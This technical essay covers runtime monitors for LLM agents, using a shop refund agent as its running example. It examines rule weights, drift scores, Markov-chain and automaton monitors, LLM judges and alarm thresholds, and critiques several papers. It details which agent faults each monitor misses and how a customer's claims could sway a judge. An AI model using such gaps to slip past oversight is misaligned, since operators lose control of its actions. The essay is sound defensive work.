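When the agent proposes an action, the monitor first uses a set of tools to decide which conditions are true. It then compares two possibilities, taking the action and not taking it. The probability of each is

P = (1/Z) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies),

where Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The monitor allows the action if P(action) − P(no action) is at least ε, a threshold that the operator sets.

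Suppose the shop has two rules: a refund requires the customer's agreement (weight 3), and a refund requires a report of damage (weight 1). Issuing no refund always satisfies both, since they restrict only refunds.

| Situation | Weights satisfied by paying | Weights satisfied by not paying | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement and damage report | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| agreement only | 3 | 4 | −0.46 |
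| damage report only | 1 | 4 | −0.91 |

With ε = −0.5, the monitor allows the refund without a damage report but not without an agreement. With ε = 0, it allows the refund only when both conditions hold, as strict rules would.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on attacked agents in six web environments. It detected 90.1% of rule violations, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. It beat the previous best guardrail by 11.3% on the team's own benchmark and by an average of 7.4% on three others. It also made 64.7% fewer calls to commercial models and took 58.2% less time. These are strong results for rules that an LLM extracted from long documents. But at the same false positive rate, the monitor would hold up 48 of every 1,000 legitimate refunds.

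The weights express uncertainty about the rules, not about whether a condition holds in a particular case. The formula receives each condition as true or false, so a damage report that the monitor identifies with low confidence counts as much as an obvious one. A weight learned from data can reflect that a condition is often misjudged, but that weight is the same for every customer. An operator who wants to treat doubtful cases differently needs a calibrated probability for each case, as in the risk-sensitive envelope of Armesto and Kolb.

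Weighting rules also lets one override another. Suppose the shop adds a rule, with a weight of 5, that customers who report damage should get a refund. If a customer reports damage but has not agreed to the refund, paying now satisfies rules with a total weight of 6, and not paying satisfies rules with a total weight of 4. The difference becomes +0.76, and the monitor allows a refund without agreement. The shop should therefore check the agreement, the amount and the ban on double refunds as separate hard rules, and use weights only for conditions that require judgment.

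## Scoring how far behaviour has diverged

A rule's verdict is the same whether a refund exceeds the limit by one euro or by a thousand, but a divergence score has to distinguish these cases. It can measure how far a value is from its limit, how unusual the recent mix of calls is, how likely a violation is later in the run, or how improbable each call is given the previous one. These measures respond to different faults, so the choice of score determines which faults can lead to the agent losing its authority.

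### Margin to a limit

Signal temporal logic gives each rule a margin, called its robustness, as well as a verdict. The margin is positive when the rule holds and negative when the agent has broken it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) defined robustness in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler (2010) developed it further in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. For the clause that caps refunds at 200 euros, a refund of *a* euros has a margin of 200 − *a*, so a refund of 180 euros has a margin of +20 and one of 260 euros has a margin of −60.

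Margins of simple statements combine into margins of whole formulas:

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| a ≤ c | c − a |
| not φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always φ | the smallest margin of φ at any step |
| eventually within k steps, φ | the largest margin of φ from now until k steps later |

Under the rule "always at most 200 euros", refunds of 180, 40 and 260 euros have margins of 20, 160 and −60. The rule's margin for the whole run is the minimum of these, −60. A run with ten refunds of 260 euros also gets −60, because the minimum does not depend on how often a violation occurs.

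Margins in different units do not combine naturally. The margin is in euros for the refund limit, readings for the limit on order readings, and steps for the email deadline. Taking the smaller of 20 euros and one step is meaningless. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units but can rank violations absurdly. A 260-euro refund against the 200-euro limit scores −60/200 = −0.30, while an email sent one step after its three-step deadline scores −1/3 = −0.33, so the late email counts as the worse violation. An operator can correct this with weights, but must then decide how many euros over the refund limit are as bad as a late email.

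Some of the most important clauses have no useful margin. For example, a customer has either agreed to a refund or not, with no degrees in between. Software can assign such a condition a fixed value, like +1 or −1, but this adds no information to the verdict.

A small positive margin also means less for a refund than for a physical system. If a car is close to the speed limit, a gust of wind can push it over, or a speedometer error can hide a violation. Refund amounts are exact, so a refund of 199 euros complies just as fully as one of 20. A series of refunds just below the limit might suggest that somebody is exploiting the limit, but detecting this requires comparing many margins with the usual ones.

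### Distance from a reference distribution

The drift score that Bhardwaj adds to his contracts has one part for broken rules and another for changes in the mix of actions:

D(t) = w_c × (weighted share of rules broken at step t) + w_d × JSD(recent mix, reference mix).

The weights w_c and w_d add up to 1. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

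JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

It is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no action in common.

Take a refund desk where the payment provider sends most receipts, so the agent rarely sends emails. The numbers are invented:

| Call | Reference share | Share in the last 20 calls | Expected calls | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find customer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6 | 6 |
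| read order | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6 | 6 |
| ask confirmation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| issue refund | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3 | 6 |
| send email | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

Only confirmations and refunds differ, and their midpoints are 0.125 and 0.225. The divergence is therefore

½ [0.20 log₂(0.20/0.125) + 0.15 log₂(0.15/0.225)] + ½ [0.05 log₂(0.05/0.125) + 0.30 log₂(0.30/0.225)] ≈ 0.053 bits.

An agent whose behavior has not changed also scores above zero, because 20 calls rarely match the reference exactly. If the calls are independent, the average score from this noise is about 0.043 bits. A standard approximation, which is a little low for so few calls, gives an average of about 0.036, with one window in twenty above 0.086. A score of 0.053 is therefore unremarkable, even though the agent has issued six refunds and asked for only one confirmation, but the ordering rule would catch the first unconfirmed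 refund.

After 200 calls in the same proportions, the divergence is still 0.053, but noise now averages about 0.004 and exceeds 0.009 one time in twenty, so the score is clearly abnormal. The agent has issued 60 refunds with 10 confirmations. If each confirmation covers one refund and each refund is 40 euros, the shop has paid 2,000 euros without the customers' agreement.

Even over a long window, the mix of calls gives no information about their order or arguments. The mix would still match the reference perfectly if the agent always issued the refund before asking for confirmation, or if every refund were ten times too large.

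For a window of fixed length, adding more kinds of action makes the score noisier. With 30 equally common kinds, an agent that behaved normally would score about 0.34 on average over 20 calls. Bhardwaj warns, to the contrary, that the divergence is unreliable when there are too few kinds of action. Using a longer window, which he also suggests, does reduce the noise.

The divergence is better suited to slow changes that break no rule, such as the rise in confirmed refunds from 5% to 9% of conversations. Measured against the shop's own reference distribution, that rise gives a divergence of only 0.0024 bits. This exceeds the one-in-twenty noise level after about 700 calls, or 230 conversations. Counting refunds per conversation would reveal the rise sooner, after about 80 conversations.

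Adding the two parts of the drift score together can hide whether the agent broke a rule. Suppose the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the contract has twelve equally weighted rules. In the window of 20 calls above, an unconfirmed refund breaks one rule, so the score is 0.7 × 1/12 + 0.3 × 0.053 ≈ 0.07. If customers instead ask only about deliveries, half the calls look up customers and half read orders. The agent breaks no rule, but the divergence is 0.24, so the score is also 0.3 × 0.24 ≈ 0.07. Any threshold that reduces the agent's authority in the first case would come close to doing so in the second.

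Bhardwaj also defines a version that reports the parts separately, which is a much better basis for action. The quiet morning would still produce a high divergence, though. He also acknowledges that a reference distribution can go out of date as the agent's tasks change, which causes false alarms.

### What 1,980 sessions show about the drift score

Bhardwaj tested his contracts in 1,980 sessions in which LLMs gave financial advice. The main experiment compared seven models with and without a contract, in six-turn sessions. Only the agents with a contract received its rules in their instructions and had a monitor that asked them to correct soft violations. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply obeyed the twelve rules. Bhardwaj planned to compare its judgments with those of a human expert, but he reports no agreement figures in his discussion of the results.

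Agents with a contract had 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, and agents without one had 0 to 0.3. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect because he thinks the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, just as a software test reveals bugs without causing them.

That explanation depends on nobody having checked the agents without a contract, but Bhardwaj writes that he replayed their sessions through the same evaluator afterwards, which produced the figures of 0 to 0.3. If the evaluator applied the same rules to both groups, the agents with a contract broke far more of them. Otherwise, the experiment compared agents with the detector on to agents with it off, which guaranteed a difference. Neither possibility shows that the monitor found violations that were already there. To show that, the same judge would have to score both groups against the same rules without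 knowing which group each reply came from.

The published drift scores appear to be simply the share of checks that failed, with no visible contribution from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The reported violations and compliance rates imply six hard and six soft rules, so a six-turn session has 72 checks. GPT-5.2 broke rules an average of 6.07 times per session, or 8.4% of the checks, and its reported drift was 0.084. Mistral Large 3 broke rules 11.06 times, or 15.4%, and its drift was 0.154. The scores of the other five models also match their failure rates, to within rounding. Bhardwaj says that the divergence detected shifts before the agents broke any rules, but these averages don't support that claim.

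Another experiment removed parts of the contract. With no rules left, none can be broken, so the drift score should fall to whatever the divergence contributes. But GPT-5.2's drift stayed at 0.084, and each of the four models tested had the same drift under all five versions of the contract. Bhardwaj concludes that the drift measure works independently of the rules. That contradicts his definition, which includes broken rules, and does not fit the main experiment, where broken rules account for the whole score. It would also be surprising for five separate sets of random sessions to agree to three decimal places.

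These results leave the formula largely untested, because the half of the score meant to provide early warning does not appear in the numbers.

### The equation behind the drift bound

Bhardwaj also offers a theorem that contracts keep drift within bounds. It starts from an assumed equation for how drift changes over time:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is a constant push away from the contract, γ is how strongly enforcement pulls the agent back, and the last term adds random noise of size σ. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that returns to an average. In the long run, drift has mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ). For example, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.2 per turn, mean drift settles at 0.10, and doubling γ halves it to 0.05.

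The mathematics is standard, but the theorem does not show that agents follow the equation, with enforcement reducing drift in proportion to how far the agent has drifted. By default, Bhardwaj's software only reports a soft violation and leaves the correction to the operator, so there may be no corrective effect at all. The paper also highlights that mean drift stays below 1 whenever γ is greater than α, but the score cannot exceed 1 anyway.

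The equation does make a prediction that data can contradict. Starting from D₀, the average drift should follow

α/γ + (D₀ − α/γ) e^(−γt),

which changes fastest at the beginning and then levels off. Bhardwaj ran 240 sessions of twelve turns to test this. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, which is about what one broken rule in twelve and then two would give. The other models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj reads the curves as confirming a return to the average, and reports that the equation explains 49 to 75% of their variation. But a curve that is flat at first and then climbs has the opposite shape, and the sessions ended before anyone could observe whether it would level off.

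The experiment also cannot show that contracts limited the drift, because agents without a contract received no drift score. One could have been calculated from their recorded sessions.

### The probability of a future violation

A score can also estimate how likely the run is to end in a violation. *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), later renamed ProbGuard, does this with a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, regardless of what happened earlier. Each state is a combination of a few yes-or-no conditions that describe the run at a given moment. Pro2Guard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and uses those counts to calculate the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state.

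One example is a household robot that must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The estimated probability that it will do so is 0.04 at the start of the task and rises to 0.34 once the fork is in the microwave. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor intervenes at that point, two steps before the unsafe state.

A similar chain for the refund agent could have these invented probabilities:

| Current state | Order read | Customer demands money | Customer has confirmed | Unconfirmed refund attempt | Finished |
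|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order read | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Customer demands money | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The unconfirmed refund attempt is the unsafe state. If the customer has confirmed or the conversation has finished, the risk is zero. Let x be the risk after the agent has read the order, and y the risk once the customer demands money. Then

x = 0.10y and y = 0.30 + 0.20x,

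which gives x ≈ 0.03 and y ≈ 0.31. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor would intervene as soon as the customer demanded money.

Even if these estimates are perfect, 69 of every 100 such interventions would interrupt a conversation that was not going to reach the unsafe state. Acting early causes false alarms, which can keep an agent from finishing its tasks. In Wang and Sun's robot experiments, a monitor that stopped the robot at a threshold of 0.1 prevented harm in 93.6% of unsafe tasks, but the robot completed only 17.54% of tasks. When the monitor instead prompted the robot's LLM to reconsider, and used a different threshold, the robot completed 80.4% of tasks, but the monitor prevented harm in only 65.37% of unsafe ones.

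In driving simulations, the monitor predicted every traffic violation and collision at low thresholds such as 0.3, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. A monitor that warned all the time would also predict every collision, so this result means little without the rate of false warnings. Still, early warnings are much more useful for a car than for the refund agent, because an enforcement point can hold a refund until the customer confirms but can't hold a collision.

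The probabilities also depend on having enough data. Wang and Sun use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small count to each possible transition so that rare events don't get a probability of zero. Suppose customers demanded money in ten recorded conversations and the agent never attempted an unconfirmed refund. Adding one to each of the four possible transitions gives that attempt a probability of 1/14, or about 0.07, above the threshold of 0.05. The monitor would then interrupt the agent because the state is rare, without any evidence that it is dangerous.

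### Surprise under a learned automaton

Wang and Sun's method requires someone to define the unsafe states. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) instead learn a state machine from the traces alone. They reduce each message or tool call to a symbol, such as "read order". They then arrange the sequences in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ, and merge all points that follow the same symbol. Finally, they delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

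If a run reads an order, asks for confirmation and reads the order again, the merge combines the two readings into one state, which creates a loop. The finished automaton has one state for each symbol plus a starting state, so it is in effect a table of which step can follow which, and how often. Across twelve collections of agent runs, the automata had between 7 and 43 states.

The surprise of a step is −log₂ of its estimated probability in the current state, and a run's score is the average over its steps. The table compares the kettle refund with the same run without confirmation, using invented probabilities:

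| Step | With confirmation | Without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| find customer | 0.95 → 0.07 bits | 0.95 → 0.07 bits |
| read order | 0.90 → 0.15 bits | 0.90 → 0.15 bits |
| ask confirmation | 0.50 → 1.00 bit | |
| issue refund | 0.80 → 0.32 bits | 0.01 → 6.64 bits |
| send email | 0.95 → 0.07 bits | 0.95 → 0.07 bits |
| Average | 0.32 bits | 1.74 bits |

A single missing confirmation stands out here but would barely change the mix of calls. But in a run of 100 calls, averaging would dilute it, so it is better to also track the largest surprise, as Cho and colleagues do.

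The automaton tracks only the latest step. If the agent gets a confirmation, rereads the order to check the price and then issues the refund, the refund gets the same 6.64 bits as an unconfirmed one. If the customer confirms order 7731 and the agent immediately refunds order 7732, the surprise is zero. Also, if an automaton is learned from traces in which the agent often skipped confirmation, skipping it counts as normal.

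Cho and colleagues altered real runs to test how much their automata constrain the order of steps. The automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. A single missing step, the fault that matters most for the confirmation rule, was harder to detect. The automaton for a shop's customer service accepted 20% of runs with a missing step, and the one for a telecom company accepted 39%.

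They then used the automata to predict which runs would fail. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they rebuilt ProbGuard without its hand-written conditions and reported its best result from 20 configurations:

| Customer-service tasks | Automaton features | ProbGuard, rebuilt |
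|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 0.941 | 0.709 |
| Airline | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| Shop | 0.779 | 0.566 |

The comparison is hard on ProbGuard, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, because its strength comes from conditions that experts write for a particular domain.

The 0.941 figure comes from a classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on runs labelled as successes or failures, using message lengths and error rates for each state as well as surprise. On one set of coding tasks, scores based only on transition probabilities reached 0.45 and 0.63, compared with 0.81 for the features taken from each state. An operator therefore needs labelled failures as well as normal traces. In most of these datasets, a failed run is one that did not complete its task, whether or not it broke a rule. The exception is ATBench, whose runs are labelled safe or unsafe, and where the AUROC was 0.894.

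Cho and colleagues also simulated a simpler monitor that stops a run when the agent keeps returning to the same states. On the shop tasks, it caught 60% of failing runs, but only 31% of the runs it stopped would have failed. That is slightly lower than the share of failures among all runs, so stopping runs at random would have been just as accurate. On the coding tasks, a very strict threshold caught 11.3% of failures with no false alarms. This setting could be useful for automatic de-escalation, where false alarms are harmful, as long as other checks catch the remaining failures.

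An automaton built from one LLM's customer-service runs accepted an average of 96 to 99% of the steps in another LLM's runs. This supports Cho and colleagues' conclusion that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behavior more than the model does, and it could make learned automata easier to maintain. For each set of tasks, a single automaton could also replay all the runs of four different LLMs. This is weaker evidence, because they had built that automaton from the runs of all four models and a near-perfect replay was to be expected.

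Failure prediction transferred less well, with the average AUROC on the shop tasks falling from 0.75 for the model that supplied the training runs to 0.68 for the others. A shop that switches to a new model could probably keep most of its automaton, but would have to retest the score. The four models date from the first half of 2025, so the result may not extend to newer agents that use the same tools differently.

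*TraceAegis* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) also looks for anomalies in traces, but organizes the steps into a hierarchy instead of a flat table of transitions. This could help with an agent that has many tools, because a rare call may be normal in one subtask and suspicious in another.

### Which faults each score would miss

An LLM judge can also read the trace and the policy and return a score. The table compares all five approaches on four faults in the refund agent, assuming that the Markov chain has the states used above and that the judge reads one conversation at a time.

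| Fault | Margin | Mix of calls | Markov chain | Learned automaton | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed refund of 260 euros | −60 | missed | missed | missed | likely caught |
| One unconfirmed refund | a verdict but no distance | lost in noise | risk rises beforehand | caught if rare in the training runs | likely caught |
| A refund of order 7732 after confirmation of 7731 | a verdict but no distance | missed | missed | missed | may be caught |
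| Confirmed refunds in 9% of conversations instead of 5% | missed | caught after about 230 conversations | missed | missed | missed |

The judge is the only one of the five that can interpret the customer's messages and compare them with the refund. But it can be wrong about events that a simple rule would classify correctly. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a judge with the full trace and policy missed 24 of 72 violations. Because the judge reads the customer's messages, a customer who claims to have agreed to everything by phone might also influence the score. A judge's stated confidence needs calibration before a monitor can treat it as a probability.

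Simple scores from another model can still work well once an operator has calibrated the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that this approach was competitive with more advanced monitors that use sequential statistical tests. Their experiments covered mathematical reasoning and attempts to elicit harmful text, so they do not show how well it would work on tool calls.

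The first three faults in the table break explicit rules, so a monitor with access to the amounts and order numbers can catch them without a score. Only the gradual rise in refunds needs a score, and a plain count of refunds per conversation detects it faster than any of the five scores.

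## Setting an alarm threshold that can be trusted

An operator must choose the divergence score at which the monitor raises an alarm. How much a single alarm can be trusted also depends partly on how rare bad runs are, which the choice of threshold doesn't affect.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, 10 of them go badly, and the monitor catches 7 of those. Each of the other 9,990 conversations can still set off a false alarm:

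| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.3% | 2,927 | 7 | 0.24% |
| 1% | 100 | 7 | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 41% |
| 0.008% | 0.8 | 7 | 90% |

The first row uses the rate that Kekatos and colleagues measured for their five generic rules. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 420 alarms to find one bad run. A rate of 1% still produces 14 false alarms for every real one. For nine in ten alarms to be real, only about one in 12,500 acceptable conversations can set off the alarm.

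The table is optimistic because it keeps detection at 7 out of 10, and a stricter threshold normally lowers detection. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a model's internal activations instead of its trace. One of them had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, but with a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instructions at least once. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator could use in practice.

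An alarm is more likely to be real when bad runs are common. If a faulty update spoiled 1,000 conversations a day, the same monitor would raise 700 real alarms and, at a 1% false alarm rate, 90 false ones, so 89% would be real. The daily number of alarms would also rise from about 107 to 790, and that increase would be much better evidence of a problem than any single alarm.

### Checking at every step

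These rates apply to whole runs, but a monitor usually checks the score after each step. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 100 steps is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Gao gives a steeper example, in which a 5% chance per check grows to 40.1% over ten independent checks. If the checks depend on each other, the total can lie anywhere between 5% and 50%, so an operator can't work it out from the rate per check alone.

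One remedy is to divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among the checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over a run of 100 steps, the operator allows each check 0.01%. This works no matter how the checks depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But the operator has to know the maximum length of a run in advance. A threshold that strict also misses an agent that takes many slightly odd steps but no extreme one.

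Many teams skip the correction. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the usual way of monitoring an LLM that grades another model's answers. After each new score, a rolling z-test compares the recent average with its normal value and raises an alarm if chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. When nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li introduced a change, the alarm came before it in 16 of 60 streams on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second.

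### Evidence that accumulates

A sequential test combines the evidence from all steps into one running total, and its false alarm guarantee holds no matter how often the monitor checks. Suppose the monitor flags unusual steps. It flags 2% of steps when the agent behaves normally and 20% when it has diverged. A flag is then ten times as likely from a diverged agent (0.20/0.02 = 10), while a step without a flag is slightly less likely (0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.816). These two numbers are likelihood ratios. The total starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by one of them at each step:

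| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Evidence | 0.82 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 54 | 544 |

With an alarm threshold of 100, the alarm sounds at step 6.

The threshold of 100 comes from treating the total as money in a game. A player starts with 1 euro and bets everything at each step that the agent has diverged. As long as the agent is in fact normal, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1. Now suppose the player stops on reaching 100 euros. If that happened in more than 1% of games, the player would end up with more than 1 euro on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So a normal agent reaches 100 with a probability of at most 1%, however long the run lasts. In general, if M_t is the total after step t,

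P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some step t) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. An e-process is a running total that can't grow on average under normal conditions.

### How long the alarm takes

Two flags at the very start of a run are enough, since 10 × 10 = 100. Usually it takes longer. The logarithm of the evidence from a diverged agent grows by an average of

0.2 × ln 10 + 0.8 × ln 0.816 ≈ 0.298

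per step and has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.61, so the expected delay is roughly 15 steps. The exact average is closer to 19, because the last flag usually carries the total well past 100. Half of the diverged runs set off the alarm by step 13.

The refund agent makes about five calls per conversation and issues the refund on the fourth. Fifteen steps therefore cover about three conversations, so an agent that pays an improper refund in each would already have paid three. For an irreversible act such as a payment, the shop needs a hard rule at an enforcement point.

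A statistical alarm is better suited to gradual change, such as the rise in confirmed refunds from 5% to 9% of conversations. Each conversation with a refund multiplies the evidence by 1.8, and each one without multiplies it by 0.958. With a 1% ceiling on false alarms, the expected delay is about 335 conversations, or about 48 minutes at 10,000 conversations a day. A single count can be enough to detect the same rise after about 80 conversations, but only if the operator accepts a higher risk of error and checks the count just once.

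These delays assume that the agent diverges from the first step. After 50 normal steps without a flag, the total has fallen to 0.00004, and six flags in a row would not set off the alarm. The usual solution, which goes back to the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, is to reset the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that two flags in a row always set off the alarm.

A monitor that keeps resetting, however, will eventually raise a false alarm, and a threshold of 100 only guarantees an average of at least 100 steps between false alarms. A threshold of 10,000 raises that minimum average to 10,000 steps, which for the shop means an average of at most about five false alarms a day, but it also roughly doubles the expected detection delay to 31 steps. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends this kind of change detection for deployed systems, where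 the operator has to balance false alarms against delay.

### Learning the threshold from past runs

The example above used known flag rates, but an operator has to estimate them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a collection of past runs labeled as successes or failures, and any model that scores a run after each step. It splits the collection in half.

With the first half, they train a simple classifier for each step number. It reads the scores so far and estimates the probability g that the run will succeed. If π is the share of past runs that succeeded, the evidence at step t is

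M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

The second factor removes the effect of how common success is. If 90% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 50% chance of succeeding, the evidence of failure is 1 × 9 = 9.

Because this ratio is only an estimate, the game may no longer be fair and the threshold 1/α may be too low. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use the second half to set the threshold. For each successful run, they record the peak value of M_t. They then use the binomial distribution to choose one of the highest peaks as the threshold. With 1,000 successful runs, a 1% false alarm rate and 95% confidence, the threshold is the fifth highest peak.

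With a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration runs, the threshold causes a false alarm in at most 1% of future successful runs. Each run counts once, however many steps it has, because only its peak score is used. A poor classifier reduces detection but does not affect this guarantee.

The second half must contain at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) successful runs, where α is the false alarm rate and δ the accepted chance that the calibration misleads:

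| False alarm rate | Successful runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.008% | 37,446 |

With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao had this problem on a set of web tasks with only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% rate. With exactly the minimum number of runs, the threshold equals the highest peak among them, so one unusual run can make the monitor nearly useless. At the rate in the last row, nine of the shop's ten alarms would be real. The shop handles enough conversations for that rate in four days, but somebody has to confirm that each one was acceptable.

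Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, where a bad run is one that ends in a wrong answer. False alarms stayed below the chosen rate in all six. These are the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, with an allowed false alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | Wrong runs caught | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
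| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score with a threshold from the same calibration | 36% | 12% |
| Raw score, no calibration of the threshold | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated evidence with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |

A rate of 31% is tolerable for the study's purpose of saving computation by stopping hopeless runs early. On one set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's accuracy while using 84% of the text. At the HotpotQA rates, 0.25% of alarms in the shop would be real, which is no better than with the generic ordering rules.

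The third row also shows why a probability from a model is not a false alarm rate. This is true even if the probability is perfectly calibrated. In an example from the same paper, a model correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. About half of all successful runs come from the first group, so an operator who stops every run with a chance below 1% stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

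*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a test on yes-or-no flags, like the one above, to a coding agent. Software searches 180 runs for a combination of simple conditions, such as a repeated action that fails again, that separates failing runs from successful ones. The learned rule flags steps, and the monitor stops the run when the evidence reaches 100. In a test on 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the text.

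Three in 22 is a false alarm rate of 13.6%, far above the 1% an operator might expect from a threshold of 100. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 35%. But even in theory, the rate for this monitor can exceed 1%, because that limit covers only the betting and not the added error from estimating how often successful runs raise flags. Chen and colleagues also chose settings that let a tenth of the successful training runs exceed the estimated flag rate.

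### One threshold against a running total

A simpler monitor raises an alarm as soon as the latest score crosses a calibrated threshold, and keeps no running total. In Sadhuka and colleagues' tests, it detected far less than E-valuator. When Schirmer and colleagues repeated the comparison with other scores, the single threshold detected about as many wrong solutions to mathematics problems as E-valuator at the same level of guarantee. It also raised the alarm earlier, after about half of the solution. E-valuator detected more in conversations where people tried to elicit harmful replies, while the single threshold detected more in a set of single replies.

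The quality of the scores probably explains much of the disagreement. Sadhuka and colleagues took their HotpotQA scores from a general model that was asked to state a probability, and those scores had an average AUROC of 0.65. Schirmer and colleagues used models trained to recognize faulty steps or harmful text. If each score is already reliable, combining it with earlier ones adds little. Their test of a weaker score also suggests that quality matters. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when they used the specialized model, but around 50% when they used the writing model's confidence in its own words.

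The comparison also included E-valuator with the uncorrected threshold 1/α. On one of the two models that solved the mathematics problems, it raised more false alarms than allowed at both the 5% and 10% limits. An operator who uses estimated rates should therefore choose the calibrated version.

Schirmer and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, instead of for 95% of them, and requires 99 acceptable runs for a 1% false alarm rate instead of 299. An operator has only one calibration set, however, and the threshold it produces may exceed the 1% rate even if the average does not. The same method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but the false alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates good runs from bad ones. With a mediocre score, a shop that wanted to catch nearly every bad refund conversation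 would also flag a large share of the good ones.

### When the judge changes

If the score comes from an LLM judge, an alarm may reflect a change in the judge rather than the agent. The judge's scores can shift when the provider updates the model or an operator edits the judge's instructions. Li separates the two causes with anchor items, a fixed set of 200 answers that people have already graded. After every few new answers, the current judge regrades a randomly chosen anchor, and a second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can widen that gap.

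The monitor attributes the main alarm to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds before it or within a set number of answers after it, and to the product otherwise. On each dataset, the anchor alarm sounded in 2 of the 60 streams without any change, within the 10% that Li allowed.

Li then made two real changes to the judge. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which graded slightly more generously. The anchors revealed this change in all 60 streams on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector with a carefully calibrated threshold, detected it in 8% and 40% of streams, respectively. The second change instructed the judge to grade more strictly, so the main monitor also reported a decline in quality. With a window of 300 answers, the monitor correctly attributed the decline to the judge in 110 of 120 streams on the first dataset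 and in every stream on the second.

The anchors have to detect a change in the judge before the monitor reacts to it. When Li used 50 anchors and regraded only one every 20 answers, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge to the product. Even the better setup needed about 500 answers to detect the new Gemini version. Anchors also go out of date when the standard changes, and a change in the judge is harder to detect when it affects only one topic.

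The shop could apply this to the classifier that decides whether a customer has reported damage. Staff would label 200 old conversations, and the monitor would regularly rescore them. If the scores changed, the shop would recalibrate the classifier before drawing conclusions about the agent.

### When the guarantees no longer hold

All these guarantees assume that future acceptable runs resemble the ones used for calibration. A new kind of task can break that assumption even when the agent isn't at fault. In the example with flags, suppose the shop starts selling furniture, and longer conversations raise the normal flag rate from 2% to 4%. The ceiling on false alarms rises from 1% to about 8%. Above a flag rate of roughly 8.1%, the evidence grows on average, so a false alarm will eventually occur.

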